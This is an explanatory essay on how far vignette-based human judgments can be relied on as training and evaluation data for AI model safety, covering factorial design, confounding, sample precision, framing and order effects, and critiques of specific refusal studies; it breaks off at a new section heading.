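# How reliable are vignette-based human judgments as data for training safe AI assistants?

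## What vignette judgments are and where assistant training uses them

A vignette is a short description of an invented case that someone is asked to judge. Social scientists use vignettes to find out which features of a situation change people's opinion of it. Companies that build conversational AI need similar information to decide which requests an assistant should answer or refuse. Asking people about invented cases is cheap and exposes nobody to a dangerous reply, but whether the answers are good enough to train on depends on how well they measure people's judgments.

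In one vignette, a user asks an assistant how to locate a phone, explaining that it is their own and that they left it on a train. The assistant gives full instructions, and people judge whether the reply was harmful. In a second version, the user says the phone belongs to a former partner who has stopped answering messages. The question and the instructions stay the same, so if people on average judge the two versions differently, the stated purpose is the likely reason.

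Survey researchers call a detail that varies between vignettes a *dimension*, and the values it takes are its *levels*. A real study would vary several dimensions. Suppose this one also varies the user's apparent age (adult or teenager) and the assistant's reply (full instructions, general information or a refusal). Two purposes, two ages and three replies make twelve vignettes. If every purpose occurs equally often with every age and every reply, the study has a *factorial vignette design*, and the researchers can estimate how a level affects the average judgment by comparing all the vignettes that have it with all those that don't. Large designs have far more vignettes than one person could read carefully, so each *respondent* (person who judges) sees only a subset, called a *deck*.

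Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran a study of this kind on chatbots. They paired requests that look neutral on their own, such as one for classic jokes, with either a benign motive (the user is a humorist compiling a coffee-table book) or a malicious one (the user wants jokes that could offend particular groups). They combined the motives with five kinds of reply, ranging from flat refusal to full compliance. Each of 480 respondents in the United States judged eight cases, for a total of 3,840 judgments.

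Levels usually simplify the dimensions they represent. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) asked 727 people when a writer ought to disclose the use of AI. Among other things, the vignettes varied how much effort the writer had put in and how deliberately the writer had steered the AI. Both are matters of degree, but the vignettes reduced them to "high" and "low". Even with this simplification, two perspectives, three purposes of writing and four two-level factors give 96 possible combinations.

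The method comes from sociology, where Peter Rossi and his colleagues were using it by 1974 to study how people rank the social standing of households. According to Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, researchers first developed factorial surveys to measure attitudes and judgments about norms, and later used them to predict behaviour. They cite a review of 441 such experiments published between 1982 and 2018, 45% of which aimed to approximate actual behaviour, a share that has risen since 2010. Safety training needs both judgments about norms and predictions of behaviour, but the method was originally meant to provide only the judgments.

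### How human judgments reach an assistant

Assistant training uses vignette judgments most directly as harm labels, which record whether a request or reply is harmful, or how harmful it is. Engineers train a classifier on many of these labels, and the classifier then blocks requests, checks replies or filters training data.

Preference pairs work by comparison. A respondent sees two replies to the same request and picks one. Engineers then fit a reward model, which gives every reply a numerical score *r*, so that the scores reproduce the choices as well as possible. In the usual formulation,

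P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

and the assistant afterwards trains to produce replies that score highly. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Adding ten points to both replies changes nothing, so a set of preference pairs can teach a reward model that one reply is worse than another while containing no information about whether either is acceptable.

Human labels are also used to check LLM judges, the language models that developers use to label or score text in place of people. Developers can then decide how far to trust an LLM judge's labels, including on text that no person will read. Zheng and colleagues ran a small check of this kind while preparing their materials. A model drafted the motives, and an LLM judge checked that each one read as benign or malicious, as intended. Six people then judged the same motives, and the researchers kept only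 the cases on which at least five of them agreed with the LLM judge.

More recently, human judgments have entered assistant training through written principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an early version in which members of the public proposed and voted on principles through Polis, an online deliberation platform, and the researchers fine-tuned a language model to follow the resulting "constitution". OpenAI later tried a method closer to vignettes. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 invented prompts and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared these rankings with those of a model told to apply the company's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. The people and the model agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content,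 sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI changed the Spec in response to some disagreements, deferred others and set some aside.

Such documents now have considerable influence on training. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which it uses at several stages of training. Claude uses the constitution to generate training data, including rankings of possible replies. Human respondents supply the same kind of rankings in preference pairs, so for this part of the data Claude, guided by the constitution, does work that people would otherwise do, and human judgment enters earlier, in the drafting. Anthropic mentions feedback from outside experts on the draft but does not mention a survey.

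On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company is exploring new training methods to teach these values and concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) observes that frontier developers around the world have begun to publish such specifications, with little independent guidance on how to write them.

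The Spec also contains examples that closely resemble vignettes. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), written before the October revision, describes them as short prompts and replies that sit near a decision boundary. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved reply supplies the plan, and the disapproved reply asks for an ethical justification first. OpenAI adds that the examples don't try to simulate a realistic conversation. They are meant to teach a rule, with the right answer already marked, and contain no data on what respondents think of the rule.

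Developers' public documents don't settle whether assistants are trained on vignette judgments, but they show that rankings of invented cases have changed a document that guides training. OpenAI also discloses that the model it used to apply the Spec had earlier been trained on data related to human preferences, but it doesn't describe the data. In January 2026 OpenAI researchers released more of the material from the 2025 study, consisting of 986 invented prompts and around 15,000 criteria for a good reply. Respondents had rated the criteria and written many of them. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents this dataset as a diagnostic tool. Neither project describes a factorial design. The prompts differ from one another in many ways at once, so they can show which reply people prefer but are of little use for finding out which detail of the case caused the preference. OpenAI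 states that the Spec is not a complete account of its training, so the lack of any mention of factorial vignettes is weak evidence that nobody uses them.

*When Robots Say No* (2025) showed respondents ten scenarios in which a person gives a robot an unsafe command, and randomly varied whether the robot complied, refused with empathy or proposed a safer alternative. Respondents rated the robot on appropriateness, trust, blame and several other scales. The study used these ratings for simple decision rules and for evaluation, but kept them out of the reward that trained the robot's policy. The paper treats its estimates as provisional because most of the sample came from a single ethnolinguistic community.

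### Label, attribute effect and absolute level

*Reliability* is how consistently repeated measurement gives the same answer. *Validity* is how well an answer measures what the researcher wants to measure. A respondent who takes "harmful" to mean "illegal" may give the same answers every month. Those answers are reliable, but a classifier trained on them would learn more about what is illegal than about what is harmful. Low reliability limits validity, because an answer that changes from week to week cannot closely track anything stable. Reliability also differs from agreement between people, since two respondents can each be consistent and still disagree.

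It is tempting to ask whether vignettes are valid and expect one answer. But a vignette study can deliver a label for a single case, such as "giving these instructions was harmful". It can deliver an *attribute effect*, meaning how much the average judgment changes when one dimension moves from one level to another. Or it can deliver an *absolute level*, the average judgment itself, such as the share of replies that people call harmful. A simple model shows how they differ. Let the judgment of respondent *i* on vignette *j* be

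y_ij = μ + βx_j + u_i + e_ij,

where x_j is 1 if the phone belongs to a former partner and 0 if it belongs to the user, u_i is the respondent's general strictness and e_ij is everything else, including lapses of attention. The attribute effect is β. The absolute level is the average of y over all the cases, which depends on μ and on how many cases of each kind the study contains. A label is y for one vignette, from one person or averaged over a few.

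A study can correctly estimate the effect of changing a detail in a vignette even when it gets the level of agreement wrong. Suppose 10% of respondents call the instructions harmful when the phone is the user's own and 70% do when it is a former partner's. A sterner wording of the question might raise these levels to 20% and 80%, but the effect would still be sixty points. This holds only if both levels have room to rise. If the higher one had started at 95%, it could not have risen by ten points, and the same wording would have shrunk the effect.

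A study can also measure an effect precisely even when individual answers are quite noisy. Suppose answers to a given case on a seven-point scale scatter around the true average with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A single answer is then a poor label, but with 3,840 independent answers, half at each level of the factor being varied, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 0.05 of a point. Averaging also helped Hitzig and colleagues. Scores built from their crowd-written criteria matched one respondent's choice between two replies a little over 60% of the time, and the crowd's averaged ordering about 75% of the time.

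Even when respondents label vignettes correctly, estimates of what influenced their judgments can be wrong. If every former-partner vignette also featured a teenager, the estimated effect of purpose would include the effect of age. Keeping only clear cases, as Zheng and colleagues did, creates a subtler problem. Respondents' labels of the motives as benign or malicious are probably sound, but the estimated effect of motive is the difference between a plainly innocent purpose and a plainly malicious one. This may be a poor guide to ordinary requests, where people often give no purpose at all.

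The overall level of judgments, such as the share of replies called harmful, can be correct by chance. If respondents judge 1,000 replies and label 50 harmless ones harmful and 50 harmful ones harmless, the share they call harmful is exactly correct even though 100 labels are wrong. More often the level is misleading, because it depends on the mix of cases. In the chatbot study, half the motives were malicious by design, so the average judgment doesn't estimate how much harm occurs in real use.

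Different training uses require different information from vignette judgments. A classifier needs sound labels, and someone must choose the cut-off above which it blocks a request, which depends on the absolute level of the judgments. Preference pairs need only differences between replies. A written principle that a stated purpose should count for something rests mainly on an attribute effect, which is how much stating a purpose changes the judgment. The same distinction between effects and levels appears in research comparing vignettes with behaviour. Forster and Neugebauer report that some earlier validation studies found vignettes got relative effects roughly right but missed the level, though their own test on hiring decisions found poor correspondence.

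### What people endorse and what users want

Vignette judgments can be used to measure what people think an assistant *should* do, or to predict what users would choose, or be harmed by, when they use it. The two can differ. For example, a respondent may sincerely believe that assistants should send people with medical questions to a doctor, and still be annoyed when one does.

In a study by Zheng and colleagues, respondents judged each reply from the user's position and preferred full compliance whether the user's motive was benign or malicious. The best-liked alternative was partial compliance, a reply with general information but no usable detail, which cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Motive had almost no effect of its own, even on ratings of whether the reply was ethically appropriate. If the target is user satisfaction, these results are useful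 evidence about how to decline a request, but they would be alarming as evidence of what an assistant should do for someone with malicious aims, and I doubt anyone would train on them for that purpose.

 

A more mundane explanation is that people who only pretend to want offensive jokes may be rating how well the chatbot did its job. The researchers could not confirm that respondents stayed in role. The people the jokes might hurt did not take part.

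Judgments about what someone should do depend on the respondent's role. Fang and colleagues found that readers considered disclosure of AI use more necessary than writers did. When the vignette described a writer who let the AI take the lead, readers became more inclined to require disclosure and writers less inclined. Because these shifts go in opposite directions, an average over both groups could show no effect.

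*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examines how the priorities people state for AI replies relate to the replies they reward. Developers already have to connect the two. In OpenAI's study, respondents ranked replies by their own preference, and the company used the rankings to revise a document about how its models should behave. OpenAI acknowledged that the study captured individual preferences on particular prompts and might not capture wider social effects, such as political persuasion at scale. Its internal reviewers therefore weighed the rankings against risks the data could not show, including that a more permissive rule might enable mass manipulation and that a model might not reliably infer a user's intent.

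## Choosing what the vignettes vary

Researchers can measure only the effects of details they decided to vary. Suppose a developer wants to know what makes people judge an assistant's reply harmful, and settles on four dimensions:

| Dimension | Levels |
|---|---|
| Topic | locating a phone, combining medicines, mixing household chemicals, investing savings |
| Stated purpose | none, harmless, harmful |
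| User vulnerability | no sign of any, a teenager, an adult in visible distress |
| Reply type | flat refusal, refusal with an explanation, general information, full instructions |

Each combination of levels makes one vignette, so there are 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 144. Respondents rate how harmful each reply is on a scale from 0 to 100.

### Dimensions, levels and impossible cases

It makes sense to vary a detail if someone could act on the result. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) followed this kind of rule in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, a study of whether office workers who use AI become less willing to ask colleagues for help. They varied details that workers or employers control, such as whether colleagues can see the exchange with the AI. They left out the AI's tone because the companies that build the models largely determine it. A developer following the same rule would include tone. After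 six experts commented on the design, the researchers added a type of task they had missed, seeking reassurance about one's work. They also ran three rounds of pilot tests with 24 people.

The vignettes should include the ordinary case, which here is a request with no stated purpose. If every vignette stated a harmless or harmful purpose, the developer would learn how much people's judgments differ between the two, but not whether a harmless purpose reassures people or a harmful one alarms them.

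Some combinations make no sense. If the harmless purpose were "I'm a nurse checking a patient's dose", a teenage user could not plausibly give it. Deleting those cases would remove 16 vignettes (four topics times four replies) and leave 128. But the nurse's purpose would then occur only with adults, so a simple comparison of purposes would partly compare ages. Rewording the level is usually better. "I'm asking for a relative" suits a user of any age and keeps all 144 vignettes.

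Leaving implausible cases in also causes problems. *Complexity, Learning Effects and Plausibility of Vignettes in the Factorial Survey Design* (Auspurg, Hinz and Liebig, 2009) found that respondents took fewer dimensions into account when vignettes were implausible or complicated. The measured effects shrank, but the judgments stayed as consistent as before, so a consistency check would not have revealed the problem. If a developer finds that vulnerability has almost no effect, the reason may be that respondents had too much to read.

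### Full and fractional designs

Each new dimension multiplies the number of vignettes. Adding five details with two levels each would turn 144 vignettes into 4,608. Researchers often respond with a fractional design, which uses only a selected part of the full set. This causes *confounding*, where two effects always change together in the selected vignettes, so no analysis can separate them.

A smaller study shows how this happens. It has two ages, two purposes and two replies, and the true average harm ratings are as follows:

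| User and purpose | General information | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, harmless | 10 | **30** |
| Adult, harmful | **20** | 40 |
| Teenager, harmless | **20** | 40 |
| Teenager, harmful | 60 | **80** |

Full instructions add 20 points in every row. A harmful purpose alone adds 10 points, as does a teenage user alone, but the two together add 50. This is an *interaction*, which means the effect of one dimension depends on the level of another.

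Now suppose the researchers use only the four vignettes in bold. The two with full instructions average 55 and the two with general information average 20, so full instructions seem to add 35 points. In the other four vignettes, the averages are 40 and 35, so full instructions seem to add only 5. Both estimates are wrong, and recruiting more respondents would make them more precise without correcting the error.

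The error comes from the interaction between the harmful purpose and the teenager. Whichever reply the user gets, ratings are on average 15 points higher when both are present or both are absent than when only one is present. In the bold half, full instructions appear only when both or neither are present, so the estimate is 20 + 15. In the other half, they appear only when exactly one is present, so the estimate is 20 − 15. This is the simplest case of a general rule in *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (Chen, 2026) that a fraction estimates the sum of the effects it confounds, each with a plus or minus sign.

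Statisticians grade fractions by their *resolution*. Kleinewiese (2022) explains in *New Methodical Findings on D-Efficient Factorial Survey Designs* that a resolution III design confounds some main effects (effects of one dimension, averaged over the others) with interactions between two dimensions. The four bold vignettes form such a design. A resolution IV design separates main effects from two-way interactions but confounds some of those interactions with one another. A resolution V design separates all main effects and two-way interactions from one another. Rocke (2025) gives a resolution IV example in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, with four two-level factors, A to D, in eight combinations instead of sixteen. This design cannot separate the interaction of A with B from that of C with D.

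In their study of AI disclosure, Fang and colleagues used a resolution IV design to cut the combinations of four two-level factors from sixteen to eight. Each respondent judged one vignette. In a footnote, they accept that main effects may be confounded with two-way interactions, but say this is no problem because their analysis leaves out interactions between these factors. That reasoning is mistaken, because leaving an interaction out of the analysis doesn't remove it from people's judgments, and in a resolution III design it would still distort the estimated main effects. If their design really is resolution IV, though, the main effects are not confounded with two-way interactions.

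Statistical software can produce a design that lacks the properties its label implies. Resolution IV designs should keep main effects separate from two-way interactions, but when Kleinewiese requested them from a widely used statistics package, it produced sets of 16 vignettes in which some two-way interactions were confounded with main effects. She recommends resolution V where feasible. Otherwise, researchers should check the pattern of confounding and publish it.

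A fraction leaves fewer vignettes to write and check, but it does not generally make the estimated effects more precise. Chen shows that for two-level factors, with the same number of participants, a fraction does not improve estimated precision on average. Each vignette receives more ratings, but there are fewer vignettes to average over.

Safety researchers have particular reason to expect the factors in a vignette to interact. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found that risk in simulated mental-health conversations depended on the combination of the user's vulnerability, the user's intent and the chatbot. The study measured what chatbots did, and people's judgments of harm might depend less on such combinations. Still, a developer who assumes that vulnerability and intent act separately could miss the most important cases.

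The 144-vignette design is small enough to use in full, and no smaller version of it is perfectly balanced. For every pair of levels to occur together equally often, the number of vignettes must be divisible by 16, 12 and 9, and the smallest such number is 144.

### Decks and precision

The researchers divide the 144 vignettes into 18 decks of 8. They recruit 540 respondents, 30 for each deck, and collect 4,320 ratings. Each vignette receives 30 ratings, and each reply type receives 1,080. Kleinewiese sets a minimum of five respondents per vignette, because one person's rating reflects that person as much as the case.

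Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. Ignoring for now that each respondent supplies eight ratings, the standard errors are

one vignette's mean: 25 / √30 ≈ 4.6

difference between two reply types: 25 × √(1/1080 + 1/1080) ≈ 1.1

The study measures the effect of a reply type about four times as precisely as it measures any single case. If the developer labels a reply harmful when its average rating exceeds 50, a vignette with a true average of 55 will be mislabeled about 14% of the time. Reducing the standard error of each vignette's mean to 1.1 would take 540 ratings per vignette, so all 540 respondents would have to judge all 144 vignettes.

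The labels can also be improved without collecting more ratings, by adding up the effects of each vignette's levels to predict its rating. The prediction draws on all 4,320 ratings and has a standard error of about 1.3, but it is accurate only if the effects do add up. In the small example above, the true average for general information for a teenager with a harmful purpose is 60, but the method would predict 52.5, because it underestimates the harm when those two warning signs occur together.

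The composition of the decks also affects precision, because some respondents are stricter than others. If every deck contains each reply type twice, a respondent's strictness affects all four types equally and cancels out of the comparison, so the standard error can be smaller than 1.1. If some decks contain mostly refusals and others mostly full instructions, differences between respondents get mixed into the comparison and the error grows. *Vignette Analysis* (2022), a special issue of the journal *methods, data, analyses*, recommends multilevel models for such data because they estimate differences between respondents separately.

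Decks of 8 vignettes can't balance the dimensions that have three levels, because 8 is not divisible by 3. Decks of 12 can, and 360 respondents would then provide the same 4,320 ratings, though each would have to read 12 vignettes instead of 8. Some researchers draw decks at random instead. Atzmüller and Steiner (2010), in *Experimental Vignette Studies in Survey Research*, point out that this confounds effects at random, whereas researchers who design their decks know which effects are confounded and can choose to confound the ones that matter least.

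Chow and colleagues followed the designed approach, using 32 vignettes in which a worker used AI and 4 in which the worker did not. Most of their 248 respondents saw eight AI vignettes, assigned by a schedule that used all 32 about equally often, and two vignettes without AI. The study collected 2,444 ratings, including about 60 for each AI vignette. That is twice as many per vignette as in the 144-vignette design, from fewer than half as many people.

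A small standard error can also give false confidence about untested topics. The figure of 1.1 describes reply types averaged over these four topics. Suppose the effect of full instructions varies from topic to topic with a standard deviation of 8 points. An average over four randomly chosen topics would then typically differ from the average over all topics by about 4 points, and adding topics would reduce that error but adding participants would not.

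### How a study of refusals assigned motives

Zheng and colleagues' experiment on chatbot refusals shows how much a result can depend on how researchers combine levels. Each respondent used four simulated chatbots, which covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. For each chatbot, the respondent chose two topics from a list of five and saw one request with a benign motive and one with a malicious one, in random order. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, had written the replies in advance. Respondents rated each reply on seven-point scales.

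The type of reply had a large effect. Satisfaction was 3.45 points lower after a direct refusal than after full compliance, and 1.41 points lower after partial compliance. The type of reply explained about 22% of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness, while the motive explained 0.04%. Averaged over all replies, a malicious motive changed the appropriateness rating by only 0.07 points.

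That average combines effects that run in opposite directions. Zheng and colleagues report regression coefficients, and summing them for each combination gives the differences below, all relative to full compliance with a benign request.

| Reply | Appropriateness, benign motive | Appropriateness, malicious motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 0 | −0.31 |
| Partial compliance | −0.66 | −0.87 |
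| Refusal with explanation | −1.92 | −1.28 |
| Redirection to a safer topic | −2.02 | −1.72 |
| Direct refusal | −3.05 | −1.97 |

When the motive was malicious, respondents rated direct refusal about 1.1 points more appropriate and full compliance about 0.3 points less appropriate. Half of all the replies were full compliance, so these effects nearly cancel in the average rating. The motive had a considerable effect on how people compared the replies, which is the useful result for a developer deciding when an assistant should refuse. Respondents rated direct refusal 3.05 points below full compliance for benign requests and 1.66 points below it for malicious ones.

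The design complicates the comparison because it split respondents into two groups. In one group, the assistant fully complied with every benign request and refused every malicious one, with partial compliance counted as refusal. In the other, it refused the benign requests and fully complied with the malicious ones. No one saw refusals of both kinds of request, so the refusal rows of the table compare different people. Respondents who saw benign requests refused also saw malicious requests fulfilled in the same session. That contrast may have made the refusals look worse, and it could account for part of the 1.1 points.

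The grouping also undermines the paper's conclusion that malicious users react more negatively to refusals than benign users do. Zheng and colleagues based this conclusion on individual interaction coefficients. But the motive and the reply together determine the group, so their regression has eleven coefficients for ten combinations of motive and reply, and the individual coefficients have no unique values. The sums of the coefficients for each combination are still meaningful, and for direct refusals they contradict this conclusion. Respondents with a malicious motive were about half a point *less* frustrated than those with a benign one.

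Many respondents probably read the motives and took them into account. The researchers assigned each motive as a line of text, such as "You are collecting personal family information to use it for blackmail." Every respondent switched between four benign roles and four malicious ones. If they had ignored the text, they should have found direct refusals equally appropriate for both kinds of motive, but they did not.

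Respondents can understand a motive more easily than they can adopt it. Someone who wanted material for blackmail would presumably resent a refusal at least as much as a genealogist with an innocent request. The lower frustration is consistent with respondents judging the malicious requests from outside and approving when the chatbot declined, but it could also match how real wrongdoers react when they expect to be refused. The study did not check whether respondents stayed in role, so we can't tell which explanation is right. A follow-up could show the same cases to a separate group as observers. If their ratings matched those of the people playing the roles, the role-play would have added nothing.

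The choice of requests may also explain the small average effect. The researchers kept the requests neutral and screened every reply to make sure it contained nothing harmful. For example, one request was "How do vaccines work?", and the malicious motive for asking was to write a speech that falsely calls vaccines harmful. A correct explanation would be of little help in writing that speech. Respondents had few dangerous replies to object to, so the study only weakly supports its advice that developers should focus on writing better refusals rather than detecting intent.

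Zheng and colleagues also compared the human ratings with scores from five specialised reward models and GPT-4o acting as an LLM judge. Each model scored all five kinds of reply with no motive, a benign motive and a malicious one. For the study's own requests, a malicious motive reversed most models' rankings, moving full and partial compliance from the top to below the other refusals. The models often scored partial compliance lowest among the forms of refusal, although respondents liked it best. The nine assistants they tested also used it less than other refusals.

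Zheng and colleagues treat this as a conflict between reward models and users. Some of it probably is, since respondents rated partial compliance above direct refusal for both motives, even on appropriateness. But a reward model that scores refusal higher when a user says they plan to blackmail someone may be working as its developer intended. The reward models date from 2024, so their rankings are poor evidence about current reward models.

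### What a short case leaves out

Each exchange in that study ended after the chatbot's first reply. A real user who is refused can rephrase the request, explain it or keep asking. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) accepted the same limitation in an experiment where respondents saw 18 replies, two or four of them refusals. Writing the replies in advance gave everyone identical material but prevented respondents from reformulating questions. This limitation may matter more in mental-health support. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites research in which users experienced refusal as part of a relationship with the assistant rather than as a single safety event.

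A full factorial design can't recover this history, because a conversation with ten replies, each of one of four types, has more than a million possible sequences. Researchers have to pick a few features of the sequence, such as whether the assistant refused twice before giving full instructions. This preserves the order of events but loses what the user said in between, which may have justified the change.

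Condensing a conversation into a vignette also makes some details easier to notice. Vignette readers are told that the user is a teenager, whereas in a long conversation the only clue may be a remark about homework forty messages earlier. Many readers would miss that clue, so a study can correctly find that people want assistants to be more careful with teenagers and still overstate how much age would affect their judgment of the full conversation.

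When a vignette omits a detail, respondents may supply their own. Imagined details that are unrelated to the dimensions being varied make the ratings noisier and increase the standard errors, but those that depend on a dimension's level bias its estimated effect. Suppose 40% of respondents assume that a teenager asking about medicines is thinking of self-harm, 10% assume the same of an adult, and the assumption adds 20 points to the harm rating. Six points of the apparent effect of age would then come from that assumption.

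Chow and colleagues dealt with this by giving everyone the same background story before the first vignette. The story described the organisation and presented the coworkers as peers on good professional terms. This reduces guesswork, but the results apply most directly to offices like the one described.

Written explanations can reveal other gaps. Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of a text's purpose on whether people wanted AI use disclosed, but some respondents said the purpose had influenced their answer. Those respondents may have been wrong about their reasons, or purpose may have influenced people in opposite directions, so that the effects cancelled out across the sample.

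Researchers can test a suspected assumption by adding the missing fact to some of the vignettes. In the medicines example, they could state that the user is in no danger. If the ratings for teenagers then fall much further than those for adults, part of the apparent effect of age was due to imagined risk.

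## Wording the question and ordering the vignettes

Researchers have to decide how to word each vignette, how to phrase the question and what order to put the cases in. These choices can change people's answers even when the facts of the case stay the same. A change caused by the wording is called a *framing effect*, and one caused by what respondents saw or answered earlier is called an *order effect*.

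The best-known framing effect comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who in 1981 asked people how to fight a disease expected to kill 600. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The other chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. The certain option leaves 200 alive and 400 dead in both versions, but 72% of people chose it when the text mentioned lives saved and 22% when it mentioned deaths. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) treats this problem as the model for framing effects in which the text stresses either the good or the bad side of the same outcome. The gap was smaller in *People conform to social norms when gambling with lives or money*, where participants making moral choices gambled 42% of the time when the options mentioned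 losses and 18% when they mentioned gains.

A developer could create the same effect by accident. One vignette writer might describe an assistant's medical advice as safe for 98 users in 100, while another might describe the same advice as injuring 2 in 100.

*Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) describes in detail a good example of order effects, a 1996 experiment by Haidt and Baron. In the vignette, Nick is selling a car from a year in which a third of that model had a serious defect. The buyer, Kathy, asks which year the car is from, and he lies. Respondents rated the lie three times, with Kathy as a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. When the stranger came first, 88% of respondents rated the lie to the friend as worse than the lie to the stranger, compared with 66% when the friend came first.

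This was in effect a small vignette study with one dimension at three levels. The order of the vignettes changed the measured effect of that dimension, which a general shift in strictness would not have done.

Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, point out that "order effect" can also refer to the order of information within a case. A chatbot vignette, for example, might state the user's purpose before or after the assistant's reply. Their own experiment varied the order of cases, using versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can stop a runaway trolley from killing five people by causing the death of one. According to Demaree-Cotton's table of results, 32% of respondents said it was wrong to divert the trolley onto another track when the most acceptable case came first, and 68% when the least acceptable case did. Opinion on pushing a man into the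 trolley's path hardly changed (76% and 80%). These percentages are rough because only 25 people saw each order, but other experiments also found that order has little effect on judgments of the pushing case. If harm judgments follow the same pattern, the order of vignettes will matter least for flagrant cases and most for borderline ones, where developers most need the labels.

### How many labels a change of wording moves

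McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. They expressed each framing effect as *d*, the difference between two average judgments divided by the standard deviation of the judgments. When each participant read only one version, the average *d* was 0.50. Small studies with weak effects were rarer than expected, probably because fewer of them are published. After the researchers added 93 hypothetical missing results to make the distribution symmetrical, the estimate fell to 0.22. The true average could be higher or lower than that, since nobody knows what the missing studies found.

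To see what this means for yes/no labels, suppose ratings are normally distributed and everything above a cut-off counts as harmful. If the cut-off lies midway between the averages for the two wordings, the share of labels that change is

2Φ(d/2) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below z. A *d* of 0.22 moves about 9% of labels, and a *d* of 0.50 about 20%. In the latter case 40% of respondents would call the reply harmful under one wording and 60% under the other, so the majority label would flip.

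Fewer labels change when the cut-off is far from both averages, but the proportional change can be larger. If 5% of respondents call a reply harmful under the milder wording, a *d* of 0.22 raises this to 7.7% and a *d* of 0.50 to 12.6%. A developer who used these answers to estimate how often an assistant causes harm would get a figure about 1.5 or 2.5 times as high as with the milder wording.

The pooled average is a poor estimate of the effect for any particular vignette. Of the 243 effects in one of the comparisons, 116 came from the original disease problem and another 91 from adaptations of it. Arithmetic on the published averages suggests that the remaining 36 effects average only about 0.3, even before the correction for missing studies. The effects also vary widely, with an estimated standard deviation of about 0.32, so the effect in a new experiment could plausibly be anywhere from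 slightly below zero to above 1. Effects were equally large online and in person.

Some changes in how a vignette is described have little effect on people's judgments. In *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors*, about 400 people judged a robot's conduct in seven scenarios, with different descriptions of the rule it followed. The descriptions had no overall effect on how good people thought the behaviour was or how responsible they held the robot. A different rule is arguably a different fact about the robot, so it might have been expected to have a larger effect than rewording alone.

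### Why a group difference is only a net shift

The calculation of 9% and 20% assumes that the stricter wording shifts everyone's answers by the same amount in the same direction. A dispute about how trustworthy moral judgments are centers on whether that assumption is reasonable.

Demaree-Cotton treats the difference between two groups as the chance that a person's judgment depends on the frame. In the car sale, the groups differed by 22 percentage points (88% versus 66%), so she concludes that 78% of people would have given the same answer in either order. Across the published effects she could convert, that share averaged about 80%. She was replying to the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who had argued that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without supporting arguments. She thinks 80% is good enough for a judgment that remains open to challenge. McDonald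 and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, object that a difference between groups does not give the probability that the frame determined a randomly chosen person's judgment.

They are right, and the car sale shows why. The experiment tells us how many people gave each answer in each order, but no one took part in both orders. The same percentages fit very different populations:

| Rates the lie to the friend as worse | If nobody moves against the trend | If as many as possible do |
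|---|---|---|
| In both orders | 66% | 54% |
| Only when the stranger comes first | 22% | 34% |
| Only when the friend comes first | 0% | 12% |
| In neither order | 12% | 0% |
| **Answer depends on the order** | **22%** | **46%** |

In both columns, the percentages add up to 88% when the stranger comes first and 66% when the friend comes first. Demaree-Cotton's 22% is the difference between these totals. It is the smallest possible figure because she assumes that nobody moves against the trend, which cannot be confirmed from the data.

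A study that finds no difference between orders is even less informative. In one trolley experiment on her list, 46% of respondents in one order and 48% in the other thought pushing the man was acceptable. Anywhere from 2% to 94% of those respondents could have answered differently in the other order, yet she suggests treating such results as close to 100% stability.

People do sometimes move in opposite directions. Her table includes a 2013 study by Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich about someone who can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Among non-philosophers, 19% thought the person was obliged to shoot when the text addressed the reader as "you", compared with 53% when the person was a man called Jim. Among philosophers, the figures were 36% and 9%. In a sample split equally between the two groups, the figures would have been 27.5% and 31%, which looks like almost no effect.

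Demaree-Cotton doubts that this is a framing effect, because readers know things about themselves that they don't know about Jim. Either way, "you ask the assistant" and "a user asks the assistant" may produce different judgments, so researchers writing vignettes about assistants should choose one wording deliberately or test both.

Showing the same people both versions is the direct way to find out how many change their answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four kinds of moral framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. They argue that comparisons between groups cannot accurately measure how far framing changes judgments, and conclude that their results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

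McDonald and colleagues also pooled the studies in which each person saw both frames, and found a *d* of 0.67. This number isn't comparable with 0.50, because it is the average change divided by the standard deviation of people's changes. It is still useful for checking Demaree-Cotton's assumption. If the changes are roughly normally distributed, a *d* of 0.67 implies that about three quarters of people move with the frame and a quarter move against it. Not all of this movement is due to framing, since people also change their answers for no visible reason. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) found that 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint of the scale within about a week, even though the question was the same.

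### Whether people can settle their own inconsistencies

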